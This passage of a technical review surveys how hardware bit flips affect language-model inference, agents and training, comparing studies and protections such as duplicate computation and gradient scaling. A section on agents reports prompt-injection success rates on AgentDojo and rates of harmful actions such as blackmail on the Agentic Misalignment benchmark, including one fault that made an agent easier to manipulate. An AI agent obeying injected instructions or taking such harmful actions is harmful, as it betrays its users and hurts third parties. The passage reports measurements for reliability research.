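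Exact match is the strictest test because it counts even harmless rewording as corruption, but it can still give a low failure rate if most faults disappear before the output. Chai and colleagues, who count any changed token, made 3,000 single-fault runs on each of six models and report 200 cases of silent data corruption (SDC). The rate is 1.1% if that is the total for all six models, or 6.7% if it is the number per model. The lower rate fits their results for individual bits better. Crashes were far more common than SDC. In 11% of the 200 SDC cases, the flip had corrupted a memory address, so the GPU read from or wrote to the wrong place, which can produce a wrong answer even when the value being read or written is correct.

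Similarity scores have the opposite weakness, because they can miss a small change that makes an answer wrong. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a fault turned a plus sign into a minus sign in the second step of a maths solution, and the final answer was wrong. A score based on shared words would barely change because of that one character. Other scores compare the directions of vectors that represent the two texts, but the vectors for "the payment was approved" and "the payment was not approved" may point in similar directions. Sun and colleagues criticise a 2023 study by Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman for relying on word matching and vector similarity, since neither may capture whether an answer is correct.

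Task accuracy measures only whether the final answer is right, so it doesn't capture other changes. It is also a net figure, so answers that a fault corrects cancel out answers that it spoils. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Sun and colleagues measured an average change of only 0.04%. But computation faults raised the scores considerably, so losses from other faults must have offset the gains.

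Accuracy is least informative about a fault's effect when a model is guessing. Huang and colleagues tested three models on XCOPA, a set of two-option questions in languages such as Estonian and Haitian Creole. Without faults, the models scored between 53% and 60%. If a model picks one of two options at random, a fault that changes its answer is as likely to make it right as wrong, so the score would stay near 50% even if the fault changed every answer.

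For code, the usual test is to run the program on a set of inputs and check the results. A missing bracket then counts as an error, but a renamed variable doesn't. This test is closer to what users care about than any text comparison, although a faulty program can still pass if the inputs don't cover the case it gets wrong.

### Faults before, during and after the first token

In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues injected faults into Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B on 13 tasks. Nine tasks were multiple-choice or yes/no questions, two were maths and two were programming. Each run had one flipped bit, at a random place in a random transformer block, and they repeated the injection ten times per question. The fault struck during prefill, while the model computed the first output token, or at a random later token (the decode stage). These are some of the scores for Phi:

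| Task | Type of fault | No fault | Prefill | First token | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | Computation | 84.00 | 82.71 | 79.35 | 84.00 |
| BoolQ | Memory | 84.00 | 81.67 | 83.11 | 84.00 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Computation | 83.03 | 82.92 | 82.90 | 82.91 |
| GSM8K | Memory | 83.03 | 80.72 | 80.22 | 82.54 |
| HumanEval (programming) | Computation | 54.27 | 52.44 | 50.00 | 53.82 |
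| HumanEval | Memory | 54.27 | 50.61 | 49.39 | 53.42 |

On BoolQ, a computation fault at the first token lowered Phi's score by 4.65 points, a loss of about one correct answer in 18. A fault during decoding left the score unchanged at 84.00. The prompt asks for the answer in a fixed format, so the first token the model generates is the answer, and a later fault cannot change it. The score would be the same even if every later token were gibberish, so this result is not evidence that decoding is resilient.

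A computation fault does less harm during prefill than at the first token because it usually hits an earlier prompt token, and the error can then reach the answer only through attention.

Averaged over the three models, the largest loss on a multiple-choice task was 4.2 points, on BoolQ, and the largest on the other tasks was 5.0 points, on HumanEval. The models' clean scores were much lower on HumanEval, so they lost a larger share of their score there, about 12% compared with about 5% on BoolQ.

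The prompt can also affect how much a fault lowers a model's score. Huang and colleagues varied the number of worked examples in Phi's prompt for the ARC science questions and injected computation faults at the first token. With these faults, the model scored 78.46 with no examples and 81.76 with ten, while its score without faults stayed fairly stable. This may be because the examples give the correct answer a larger lead over the other options. Huang and colleagues warn that very long prompts can reduce accuracy.

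### Mathematics and programming

In maths and programming tasks, the model generates many tokens before it completes an answer, so a lasting weight fault has more chances to do harm. On GSM8K, an early weight fault lowered Phi's score by 2.3 to 2.8 points, while a computation fault at any stage lowered it by only about 0.1.

On HumanEval, by contrast, a computation fault at the first token lowered Phi's score by 4.3 points, almost as much as a weight fault. That is only seven of the 164 problems, but the other two models lost 3.6 and 4.0 points, so the effect is probably real. The HumanEval prompt contains no worked examples, whereas the GSM8K prompt contains eight. After a wrong first token, a model without examples to follow may be more likely to produce code that doesn't run.

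The HumanEval losses in the decode column are small partly because of how the experiment timed its faults. The model could generate up to 512 tokens, and the faults hit random steps within that limit, including steps after a short program was complete. If a program takes 128 tokens, three quarters of the faults come after its end, and the loss from a fault that hits while the model is writing the program would be about four times the measured figure.

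Huang and colleagues injected faults at the 2nd, 4th, 8th, 16th, 32nd and 64th steps. On both GSM8K and HumanEval, Phi was less likely to recover from early faults than from late ones. They suggest that early tokens set up the problem and the line of reasoning, while later tokens tend to fill in details.

Huang and colleagues then took a single GSM8K problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. At most steps, almost all the runs still reached the right answer, but at two steps, accuracy fell by up to 10%. They saw the same pattern in other problems, and think the critical steps produce tokens such as the numbers in a calculation, rather than words like "the".

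That is plausible, but they didn't test it. A fault also has to change the token before the token's importance can matter, and this is easier when the two highest logits are close together. A step could therefore be critical because its token matters or because the top two logits were close. Recording the gap between them at each step would help separate the two explanations. An experimenter could also replace the token at each step by hand and see whether the final answer changes.

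### Generating the first token twice

Since the first token determines so many answers, Huang and colleagues propose computing it twice. The model processes the prompt, fills the KV cache and produces the first token. It then processes the last prompt token again, using the stored cache for the rest of the prompt, to produce a second copy. The model continues if the copies match; otherwise, the software discards the work and starts again. A third copy and a majority vote could correct the error without a restart.

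In tests with computation faults during prefill and at the first token, the method caught 82.20% of the faults that reduced accuracy. It increased the time to the first token by only 3.37% because the second pass processes one token instead of the whole prompt.

Most of the missed faults had damaged the cache during prefill. Both copies of the first token then depend on the same wrong entries, so they can match even when they are wrong. A corrupted weight or a defective circuit that makes the same mistake each time would cause the same problem, but the evaluation didn't include these. The method also requires greedy decoding.

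The check is much less useful for a long maths solution or program. It protects only the first of perhaps hundreds of tokens, and the critical steps on GSM8K came later. Computing every token twice would catch more computation faults but roughly double decoding time.

### End-to-end results from a second study

Sun and colleagues measured resilience on a larger scale, with over 13 million injections across nine datasets and several models. They flipped one or two bits in a computed value, or two bits in a weight. They left out single flips in weights because error-correcting memory would repair them. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they divided each score with faults by the score without:

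$$\text{normalised performance} = \frac{P_{\text{fault}}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

Performance fell by 2.28% on average. The largest drop was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with a faulty weight. The drop was 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks and 3.2% on text-generation tasks.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. On the multiple-choice tasks, the software computed a score for each option and chose the highest, so a fault could shift all the scores without changing the choice. When the model has to write out its answer, a fault can make it go wrong at any token.

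Sun and colleagues found that weight faults did more damage than computation faults, while Huang and colleagues found the reverse for multiple-choice questions at the first token. Timing explains most of this difference. Sun and colleagues corrupted the weight before the model processed the prompt, so their experiment is closest to Huang and colleagues' tests at the prefill stage, where weight faults also harmed Phi more than computation faults did on BoolQ, GSM8K and HumanEval.

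The sizes of the losses are harder to reconcile. On GSM8K, a weight fault during prefill lowered Phi's score by 2.8% relative to its clean score. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a faulty weight lowered Falcon3-7B's score by 9.36% and Qwen2.5-7B's by 13.09%. The second flip probably accounts for part of the gap. The number format may also have contributed, since Qwen2.5 normally uses bfloat16, which is more vulnerable than Phi's float16.

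Sun and colleagues also tested whether writing out its reasoning helps a model withstand faults, by comparing normal GSM8K answers with answers to prompts that asked for only the final number. Computation faults during the written reasoning hardly affected the result, which fits the tiny losses Huang and colleagues measured. Weight faults reduced performance to around 90% of normal, which was still better than without written reasoning. The models sometimes recovered from a wrong token in the middle of a solution, but they could not recover from a fault in the final answer.

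A model can also recover through beam search, which develops several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. If a fault inserts an unlikely token into one candidate, another can outrank it. In tests with computation faults, beam search was more resilient than greedy decoding for two models specialised in translation and summarisation, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant for the general-purpose models. Two candidates gave most of the benefit, and using more only increased running time.

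### What the wrong text looks like

Sun and colleagues sorted the wrong GSM8K answers into distorted ones, whose repeated or meaningless tokens let the user see that something is wrong, and subtly wrong ones, which read normally but contain a mistake. Most were subtly wrong, except when weight faults were injected into Qwen2.5-7B. Flips in the two highest bits caused most of the distorted answers, and flips in the mantissa caused none.

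In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted faulty outputs into four categories: malformed tokens, switches between languages, faulty reasoning in fluent text, and answers that stop too early. They flipped each bit of the models' weights with a fixed probability, the bit error rate, and tested the models on competition maths and programming. Huang and colleagues also saw faults make DeepSeek switch from English to Chinese.

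On the maths problems, most wrong answers at low bit error rates were fluent text with faulty reasoning. Language switches and early stops appeared as the rate rose, and malformed tokens dominated at the highest rates. In programming, faulty reasoning dominated up to a rate of 10⁻⁹, and above that all the wrong outputs were malformed tokens.

Wen and colleagues attribute the sharper change to the strict syntax of code, but they used different models for the two tasks, so the models could also be the cause.

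These rates are not comparable with one flip per run. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so a rate of 10⁻⁹ means about 112 flips. At 10⁻¹², the lowest rate in the study, only about one run in nine would have any flips, so much of the faulty reasoning at that rate may be the models' ordinary mistakes. The experiment shows how wrong answers change as faults accumulate, but it isn't strong evidence about what a single flip does.

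### From text to actions

In an agent, a language model chooses an action, such as a call to a software tool, and receives the result before choosing the next action. A wrong output may change a bank record or send a message, but the agent may also detect and repair the mistake. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) traces faults across 6,814 executions of 218 tasks, including more than 4,300 executions with a fault.

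Each faulty execution had two flipped bits in one randomly chosen weight, which stayed wrong until the execution ended. The tools and the rest of the software worked correctly. Each task had 8–13 clean executions and 15–25 faulty ones, and the tasks came from three benchmarks:

- HomeBench tests commands for smart-home devices. The agent has only one turn per task.
- AgentDojo tests agents that use tools over several turns, with some of the data containing malicious instructions.
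- Agentic Misalignment places the agent in fictional situations where it could take a harmful action, such as blackmail.

AgentDojo was the only benchmark where an agent could repair an earlier mistake. Rubey and colleagues looked at malformed tool calls and at endless repetitions, in which the model emits the same token until it reaches the output limit. An execution counts as a recovery if the agent still completes the user's task:

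| Model | Tasks completed, clean | Tasks completed, faulty | Endless repetition | Malformed calls | Recovery after malformed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 56.0% | 52.3% | 11.3% | 11.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.0% | 57.0% | 1.3% | 61.4% | 25.9% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 32.0% | 28.4% | 4.8% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

Some agents noticed that the change they wanted hadn't happened and issued a corrected call. Others compared their call with the tool's description, found the mismatch and rewrote the call. The recovery rates look low partly because even agents with no injected fault completed only 32–56% of the tasks, so an agent that repaired its call could still fail for reasons unrelated to the fault.

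No agent recovered from endless repetition, partly because the AgentDojo benchmark ends the execution when a turn contains no valid action. Agents might complete some of these tasks if software stopped the repetition and reran the model, although the wrong weight would still be there on the next attempt.

The rate of malformed calls is hard to interpret because Rubey and colleagues describe it once as a share of executions and once as a share of tool calls, and they give no rate for runs without faults. Faults are unlikely to have caused most of Qwen3.8-27B's malformed calls. Two random flips in a 16-bit weight include the top exponent bit only one time in eight, far below the 61.4% malformed-call rate, and this model completed more tasks with faults than without. It probably makes many malformed calls without faults too. If so, the recovery rate mainly measures how well the agent handles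 its ordinary mistakes.

### The cost of getting stuck

Faults also made the agents write more. For Qwen3.6-27B, output tokens rose by 38.0% on average across the three benchmarks. The increase was largest on HomeBench, where the average output grew by 51.3%, from 1,656 tokens to 2,505. Accuracy on HomeBench fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. Output grew by 31.7% on Agentic Misalignment and 5.6% on AgentDojo.

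In Rubey and colleagues' data, executions with endless repetition accounted for 96.0% of the additional tokens. Without them, the increase would have been only about 1.5%. Almost all of the increase therefore came from agents that got stuck, although the paper attributes it to recovery. A simple check for repeated tokens could prevent much of it.

A failure can also make an execution shorter. On AgentDojo, the number of turns fell by 5.1% and input tokens by 3.5%, partly because executions that got stuck ended early. A monitor that flags only unusually long executions would miss failures that end early.

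### Valid actions with the wrong content

Some faults made the agent take a wrong action even though its text was fluent and its tool calls were valid. Rubey and colleagues give examples from all three benchmarks, including a misread number, an unjustified change to a transaction and a report sent to the wrong place. Software that checks whether a call has the right format would accept all of these.

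Rubey and colleagues don't measure how often this happens and leave the question for future work. Measuring it would require comparing each action with what the user asked for, since another clean run may choose a different but equally good action. A wrong action is also harder to undo than a wrong sentence. For example, if an agent sends money to the wrong account, completing the rest of the task correctly doesn't return the money.

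### Prompt injection and harmful actions

A fault might also make an agent easier to manipulate. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Rubey and colleagues measured how often these attacks succeeded on the AgentDojo benchmark. They counted only pairs of clean and faulty runs in which the agent read the hidden instructions and completed the user's task, so that agents too damaged to do anything wouldn't look secure.

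For Agentic Misalignment, they report how often the agent took the harmful action and how often a classifier judged its behaviour harmful. These are all the results:

| Measure | Model | Clean | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful prompt injection | Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| Successful prompt injection | Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Successful prompt injection | Granite4.1-30B | 51.3% | 49.7% |
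| Harmful action | Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Harmful action | Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Harmful action | Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Harmful according to classifier | Qwen3.6-27B | 38.9% | 46.7% |
| Harmful according to classifier | Qwen3.8-27B | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Harmful according to classifier | Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% | 4.5% |

On average, faults made almost no difference to prompt injection. Harmful actions became more common in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly less common in the other two models.

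The rise from 33.3% to 42.2% could easily be due to chance. The percentages for the faulty runs are consistent with samples of about 90 executions per model. If the clean samples were equally large, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be about 14 points, which is larger than the 8.9-point rise. The decreases in the other two models are even smaller. Repeated executions of the same scenario are also less informative than executions of different scenarios. The classifier's results come from the same executions, so they aren't independent evidence.

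An average can also hide a few dangerous faults. Rubey and colleagues took one fault that had led to a successful prompt injection in Qwen3.6-27B and reran all the AgentDojo tests with the same two bits flipped. Attacks succeeded in 43.0% of cases, compared with 31.0% without the fault. In the tasks that use the chat program Slack, the rate rose from 57.0% to 92.0%. The agent completed 58.0% of its tasks with the fault and 56.0% without it, so measuring task performance alone would not have revealed the harm.

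Rubey and colleagues selected this fault because it had already caused such a failure. The repeated tests provide some evidence that the fault weakened the agent, because nearly all were new cases. But they can't show how common such faults are, and the Slack figure probably exaggerates the effect because it comes from the group with an especially large change. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from normal variation between executions.

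To measure how common these faults are, researchers would have to repeat the full set of tests for many randomly chosen faults. The average over single executions isn't sensitive enough. If one fault in a hundred raised the attack success rate by 12 points and the other 99 had no effect, the average would rise by only 0.12 points.

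## Faults during training

An error during training can change the model itself, whereas an error while a finished model is in use usually affects only one answer or task. Each of the thousands or millions of training steps starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a fault that lasts one clock cycle can affect every later step.

### From one activation to the weights

A training step begins with a forward pass, in which a language model predicts the next token at each position of the training text. The loss measures how far the predictions are from the real text. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse order and computes gradients, the slopes of the loss with respect to each activation and each weight. Finally, an optimiser uses the weight gradients to update the weights.

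For a layer that computes $Y = AW$, let $G$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $Y$. The backward pass computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = G\,W^T, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = A^T G$$

The previous layer receives the first result and the optimiser receives the second. How much of the update an error can reach depends on where it starts:

| Wrong value | What it can change in the same step |
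|---|---|
| Activation $A$ | Later activations, the loss, and the gradients in every layer |
| Gradient $G$ | Weight gradients in this layer and all earlier ones |
| Finished weight gradient | The update of that weight |

Forward-pass errors can't easily produce enormous gradients. The backward pass starts at the logits, where the gradient for token $i$ is its predicted probability, minus 1 if it is the correct token. This lies between −1 and 1 however wrong the logits are, unless they contain a NaN. A huge activation can still enlarge the gradients of the weights that multiply it, but normalisation caps the inputs to many layers. A fault in the backward pass can make a gradient enormous directly. For example, flipping the top exponent bit of a bfloat16 gradient of 0.000001 changes it to about 3 × 10³², and the error then propagates to earlier layers.

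### What the optimiser remembers

Most language models train with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient $g$ and one of the gradient's square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

If we ignore weight decay and a correction for the first few steps, each update moves the weight by $\eta\, m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

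If $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, and a fault raises a weight's gradient from its usual 0.01 to 1,000 for one step, $m$ jumps to about 100 and $\sqrt{v}$ to about 32. The weight therefore moves only about three times as far as usual on that step, although the gradient is 100,000 times larger. Since $m$ falls by only 10% per step, the weight keeps moving in the same direction for a while, covering about 32 normal steps in total. Because $v$ decays far more slowly, the weight then moves at less than half its normal speed for about 15,000 steps.

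Gradient clipping reduces the damage. If the combined L2 norm of all the weight gradients exceeds a limit $\tau$, the software multiplies every gradient by $\tau$ divided by that norm. With a limit of 1, the wrong gradient in the example becomes 1, and the slow period shrinks to about 1,200 steps. But the correct gradients also become about a thousand times smaller, so the model learns almost nothing from that step.

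Altenbernd and colleagues describe the effects of numerical overflow. Without clipping, the square of a gradient above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ is infinite in float32, so $v$ becomes infinite and stays infinite. The update is then always zero, and in one of their runs training stalled completely. With clipping, if all the gradients are finite but their norm is infinite, the multiplier becomes zero and sets every gradient to zero. The optimiser then moves all the weights in the direction of their old averages. If a gradient is infinite, multiplying it by zero gives NaN.

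### Averaging across machines

In data-parallel training, many GPUs, or groups of GPUs, hold copies of the same model and process different text. They average their gradients before each update, which divides an error on one of $N$ copies by $N$. This helps with moderate errors, but if a bit flip makes one copy's gradient 65,536 times too large, averaging over 1,024 copies still leaves an error 64 times the size of the correct gradient. If a value in one copy's gradient is NaN, the corresponding value in the average is also NaN, however many copies there are.

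If a fault corrupts one copy's gradients before the copies average them, every copy makes the same wrong update. The copies stay identical, so comparing their weights won't reveal the fault. A fault that changes one copy's weights after the averaging makes that copy differ from the others.

Altenbernd and colleagues point out that one GPU could also make the global gradient norm infinite. Clipping would then discard that step's work from every GPU, possibly thousands. They trained on a single GPU and didn't test this.

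### Short-lived and lasting effects

Xia and colleagues measure how long the effect of a fault lasts by comparing the largest rise in the loss with the rise that remains at the end. Let $\Delta_t$ be the faulty run's loss minus the clean run's loss at step $t$. If the first fault occurs at step $f$ and training ends at step $T$, the two measures are

$$D_{\max} = \max(\Delta_f, \Delta_{f+1}, \ldots, \Delta_T), \qquad D_{\text{final}} = \Delta_T$$

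A fault's effect is short-lived if the deviation in loss rises above the noise floor but returns to it by the end of training, and lasting if the deviation is still above the floor at the end. This classification depends on when training stops, because the effect of a fault shortly before the end has little time to fade. Two models can also have the same loss but different weights.

Researchers had seen delayed damage before they studied it in language models. *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (He, 2023) reports more than 2.9 million injections into the training of image classifiers, an object detector, a translation model and a maze-solving network. Each injection imitated one bit flipped for one clock cycle in a version of NVDLA, the open-source accelerator described earlier, adapted for training. Between 82.3% and 90.3% of the faults had no significant effect on final accuracy, but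 some of the others did damage that became visible only later.

In the pattern called slow degradation, training accuracy fell over 10 to 100 steps and stayed low long after the fault had gone. This happened only with optimisers that, like AdamW, divide by a history of past gradients. In these runs, the history values had reached 3.6 × 10⁹ or more. In another pattern, training accuracy looked normal but test accuracy fell, because the fault had corrupted batch normalisation's running averages, which the network uses in testing but not in training.

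When a backward-pass fault caused slow degradation, the training loss looked normal throughout, but the abnormal history values appeared within two steps of the fault. The remedy proposed by He is to check these values against a limit and repeat the last two steps if they exceed it. The check adds at most 0.025% to the running time when nothing is wrong. The derivation of the limit assumes that weight gradients follow a normal distribution, which makes extreme values very rare. Altenbernd and colleagues doubt that such a limit suits language models, whose gradients can become very large without a fault.

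### Training on defective machines

Ma and colleagues studied real hardware defects by pairing each of fifteen defective machines with a healthy one and training the same model on both. They used a compiler that fixes the order of operations. All the healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the defect.

Errors accumulate during training, which makes it hard to tell a new error from the consequences of an old one. Ma and colleagues therefore copied the correct values from the healthy node to the defective one, much as in a restoration test. In one experiment they did this after every attention or MLP computation, and in another they copied the weights after every optimiser step. In a third, they copied nothing and let the errors build up.

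Error rates varied widely between nodes in the first experiment. On Node 11, the worst, 2.9% of the attention outputs in the forward pass were wrong. Node 15 had no errors in the forward pass, and only about 7 in 10^15 of its MLP values in the backward pass were wrong. Errors came in bursts, and some nodes computed everything correctly for long periods. A few wrong values had relative errors of more than a billion, though a relative error can be that large simply because the correct value is close to zero.

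In the second experiment, the largest deviation in the weight gradients was 5.1% of the length of the correct gradient. A deviation of that size can rotate the gradient by at most 2.9°. It could still matter for individual weights, because AdamW rescales each weight's update separately and a small error can be larger than a very small gradient.

Without copying, the defective and healthy nodes had loss curves that looked the same during pre-training, but their weights drifted apart. The weights drifted at about the same rate on most nodes, however often the nodes made errors. Node 13 made no errors until step 450, and then its weights also began to drift quickly. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error only pushes training onto another path, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how fast the paths separate. If so, a harmless rounding difference could have the same effect, and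 drift alone isn't evidence of a worse model.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six sets of questions and, for comparison, repeated the training on a healthy node with the examples in a different order. On CosmosQA, a reading test, the new order changed 6.7% of the model's answers. The defects generally changed no more answers than that. The major exception was Node 6, where the loss jumped near the end of training and the model's accuracy was zero, compared with 90.8% on the healthy node and 56.3% before fine-tuning. Other nodes had similar jumps earlier in the run and recovered.

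The 5.1% figure comes from a pre-training experiment without loss spikes, so it is not an upper limit for every training run. Copying values after every computation also reduced the number of errors, probably because it left the chips idle more often. Node 14 rarely made an error under this procedure, but its gradients were wrong at every step when Ma and colleagues copied only the weights. On the other hand, each model trained entirely on one defective node, so no healthy copies of the model diluted the errors.

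### Why the training settings matter

A follow-up with twelve defective nodes varied the training settings. The model had 24 layers and trained for 5,000 steps:

| Learning rate | $\beta_2$ | Final loss, healthy node | Final loss, worst defective node | Nodes over 0.5% worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 2.675 | 2.679 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 2.635 | 2.643 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | 2.613 | Training diverged | 5 |
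| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 2.758 | 2.843 | 6 |

The highest learning rate gave the best result on healthy hardware but the worst on defective hardware. It was most dangerous early in training. By step 2,000, the warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually to its target, had finished. Defective nodes that started from a healthy node's checkpoint at that step, with the same learning rate, reached a final loss at most 0.05% above the loss on healthy hardware.

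Model size mattered too. One node made no errors with the standard model but produced NaNs with a wider one. Skipping the steps with NaNs didn't stop the run from diverging after about 1,500 steps. The gradients had been growing before the first NaN, so removing the NaNs left the other errors in place.

### Faults in matrix-multiply instructions

Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults at locations they chose while training a 60-million-parameter LLaMA-type model. They flipped a bit in an input to the matrix-multiply instructions in about one in ten of the first 1,000 training steps. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss. Flips in bits 10 and 11 raised it, and flips in bits 12 to 14 produced NaNs.

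They then injected faults into one GPU program at a time, five from the forward pass and ten from the backward pass. The gradient norm was usually about 2 and rose to between 100 and 10¹⁹, or to infinity, only when the fault was in the backward pass. Backward-pass faults also caused almost all the measurable increases in the final loss. Forward-pass faults could push attention scores as high as 3 × 10²⁰ or cause a jump in the loss that disappeared immediately. As on the defective nodes, the weights drifted in every run.

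The damage depended strongly on how often the fault recurred. For one bit in one backward-pass program, the results after 1,000 steps were:

| Steps with a fault | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

All these runs took place during the 1,000-step warm-up, so the same faults may do less harm later in training.

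Altenbernd and colleagues also trained models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, but only to test a detector. They injected a fault about every 100 steps into the two backward-pass programs where faults had done the most harm. After 10,000 steps, the largest model's loss was 3.34, compared with 3.26 without faults. Across the models, the faults set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault.

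The detector checks for sudden changes in the size of the weight updates and repeats the step when it finds one. This restored the normal loss in all three models and added about 1% to the running time. However, the injector was off during the repeated steps, so the test didn't cover a defect that causes the same error again.

### Faults in queries and keys

Xia and colleagues found that some forward-pass faults do leave a lasting effect. They trained two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and NanoChat-GPT-124M, and injected errors into one component of one transformer block at a time. In 1% of steps, they chose 100,000 numbers in the component's output and flipped four random bits in each. If the numbers are 16-bit, this would flip the top exponent bit in a quarter of them, or about 25,000 per faulty step.

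| Component with forward-pass faults | Largest rise in the loss | Rise left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | Small | Among the largest |
| Values, MLP and block outputs | Large | Smaller |
| Normalisation outputs | Large | Large |

Softmax masks query and key errors here too, but Xia and colleagues argue that the wrong attention pattern still affects later updates. The injected errors don't persist, so any lasting effect must reach later steps through the weights or the optimiser's averages, but the paper doesn't trace the effect that far.

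Normalisation may explain part of the difference. An MLP error can make a token's residual stream very large. During the backward pass, normalisation divides the gradient by the same large number it used on the activations, so the layers before it learn almost nothing from that token. A query or key error leaves the residual stream at its normal size, so normalisation does not shrink the wrong gradients. Tracing the gradients could test this.

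The result held for SmolLM2 when Xia and colleagues changed the layer, reduced the fault rate to 0.1% of steps, or corrupted 1% of each tensor instead of a fixed number of elements. The run had about 800 steps, so the lower rate means about one faulty step. The final deviation is limited evidence because it compares the loss at a single step and the run ended soon after the faults.

For backward-pass faults, the location mattered much less. Most of them caused similarly large deviations.

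### Protecting the two passes differently

TrainSDC, the protection system that Xia and colleagues built from these results, has three parts:

- It computes the queries and keys twice and compares a short fingerprint of each result.
- In four layers, it measures how much each residual addition changes the size of the activations, and compares the change with that on the other GPUs.
- It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the weight gradients by 2¹⁵ before the update.

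If either of the first two checks raises an alarm, TrainSDC discards the step's gradients and repeats the step.

The third part scales gradients up to make bit flips less harmful, but it doesn't detect errors. As the exponent formula shows, flipping a 0 in the exponent enlarges a number, and flipping a 1 shrinks it. The exponent field of a bfloat16 gradient of 2⁻²⁰ is 01101011, and flipping the fourth bit from the left makes the gradient 65,536 times too large. Multiplying the gradient by 2¹⁵ changes the field to 01111010, so flipping the same bit makes it 65,536 times too small. The top bit stays 0 for any scaled gradient below 2, so scaling doesn't protect against flips of that bit.

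Xia and colleagues tested TrainSDC on models with the architectures of Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, trained on six GPUs. There were 813 faults, about one per step, and each corrupted either 10 or 100,000 numbers:

| Model and protection | Final deviation, 10 numbers | Final deviation, 100,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 0.0172 | Not finite |
| Llama, gradient scaling only | 0.0003 | Not finite |
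| Llama, full TrainSDC | −0.00004 | 0.0006 |
| Qwen, none | 0.0230 | Not finite |
| Qwen, gradient scaling only | 0.0011 | Not finite |
| Qwen, full TrainSDC | 0.000004 | 0.0006 |

Without faults, the protection added 1.65% to the time per step for Llama and 6.76% for Qwen. These figures therefore don't include the time spent repeating steps. When a step was repeated, no fault was injected into the repeat. TrainSDC is designed for transient faults, and a permanent defect that made the same query error twice would pass the comparison.

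With 10 corrupted numbers, the checks caught only 43% of the forward-pass faults in Llama and 41% in Qwen. The final loss was still almost the same as in the clean run, so the missed faults must have done very little harm.

### Do forward-pass faults matter?

Altenbernd and colleagues consider the forward pass generally robust, while Xia and colleagues found lasting damage from query and key faults. Tyagi and colleagues go further. In 7,664 training runs of two GPT-2 models, with one faulty GPU out of 16, faults in forward-pass outputs did about as much harm as faults in the gradients passed between layers. At matched fault rates, each caused up to about 60% of runs to crash. The three experiments differ in almost every respect:

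| | Altenbernd and colleagues | Xia and colleagues | Tyagi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Inputs to matrix-multiply instructions | Outputs of model components | Outputs and gradients, with patterns from a simulated GPU |
| Dose | One bit position in one part of the GPU, usually 1 step in 10 | Four bits in 100,000 numbers, 1 step in 100 | Recorded patterns, from 1 step in 1,000 to every step |
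| Model | 60 million parameters, first 1,000 steps | 124 and 135 million parameters, about 800–950 later steps | 124 and 355 million parameters, full training runs |
| Measure | Final loss and gradient norm | Largest and final deviation in the loss | Crashes, and changes of over 1% in perplexity |

The measures alone could explain part of the disagreement. Final loss varied by about 0.006 between random seeds in Altenbernd and colleagues' clean runs, so they couldn't attribute a smaller change to a fault. Xia and colleagues' noise floor, from repeats of the same run, was only about 0.0005. A final deviation of 0.003 would therefore count as a lasting effect in Xia and colleagues' experiment but as no effect in Altenbernd and colleagues'.

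TrainSDC's own test provides the best evidence that the dose matters. With 10 corrupted numbers, gradient scaling alone removed about 98% of the final deviation in Llama and 95% in Qwen, although it does not address forward-pass errors. At this dose, most of the damage therefore came from backward-pass faults, as Altenbernd and colleagues would expect. With 100,000 corrupted numbers, scaling was not enough, and the forward-pass checks were essential. Forward-pass faults therefore seem to matter mainly when they corrupt many values at once or recur often. An experiment with the same model and injector at several doses would be a better test.

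Tyagi and colleagues also found that faults in finished weight gradients did little harm. They attribute this to averaging across GPUs, which they say doesn't weaken errors in activations or in the gradients passed between layers. In purely data-parallel training, however, those errors also reach the other GPUs only through averaged weight gradients. A likelier reason is that an error in a finished weight gradient stays in one layer, while errors in activations or passed gradients spread to many layers before the averaging.

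Between 57% and 76% of the runs ended within 1% of the clean perplexity, depending on the model and number format. Faults in up to 1% of steps made no measurable difference. When the fault was active at every step in float16, the median perplexity was 28.58, compared with 28.54 in a clean run, but the worst 5% of runs ended above 192.

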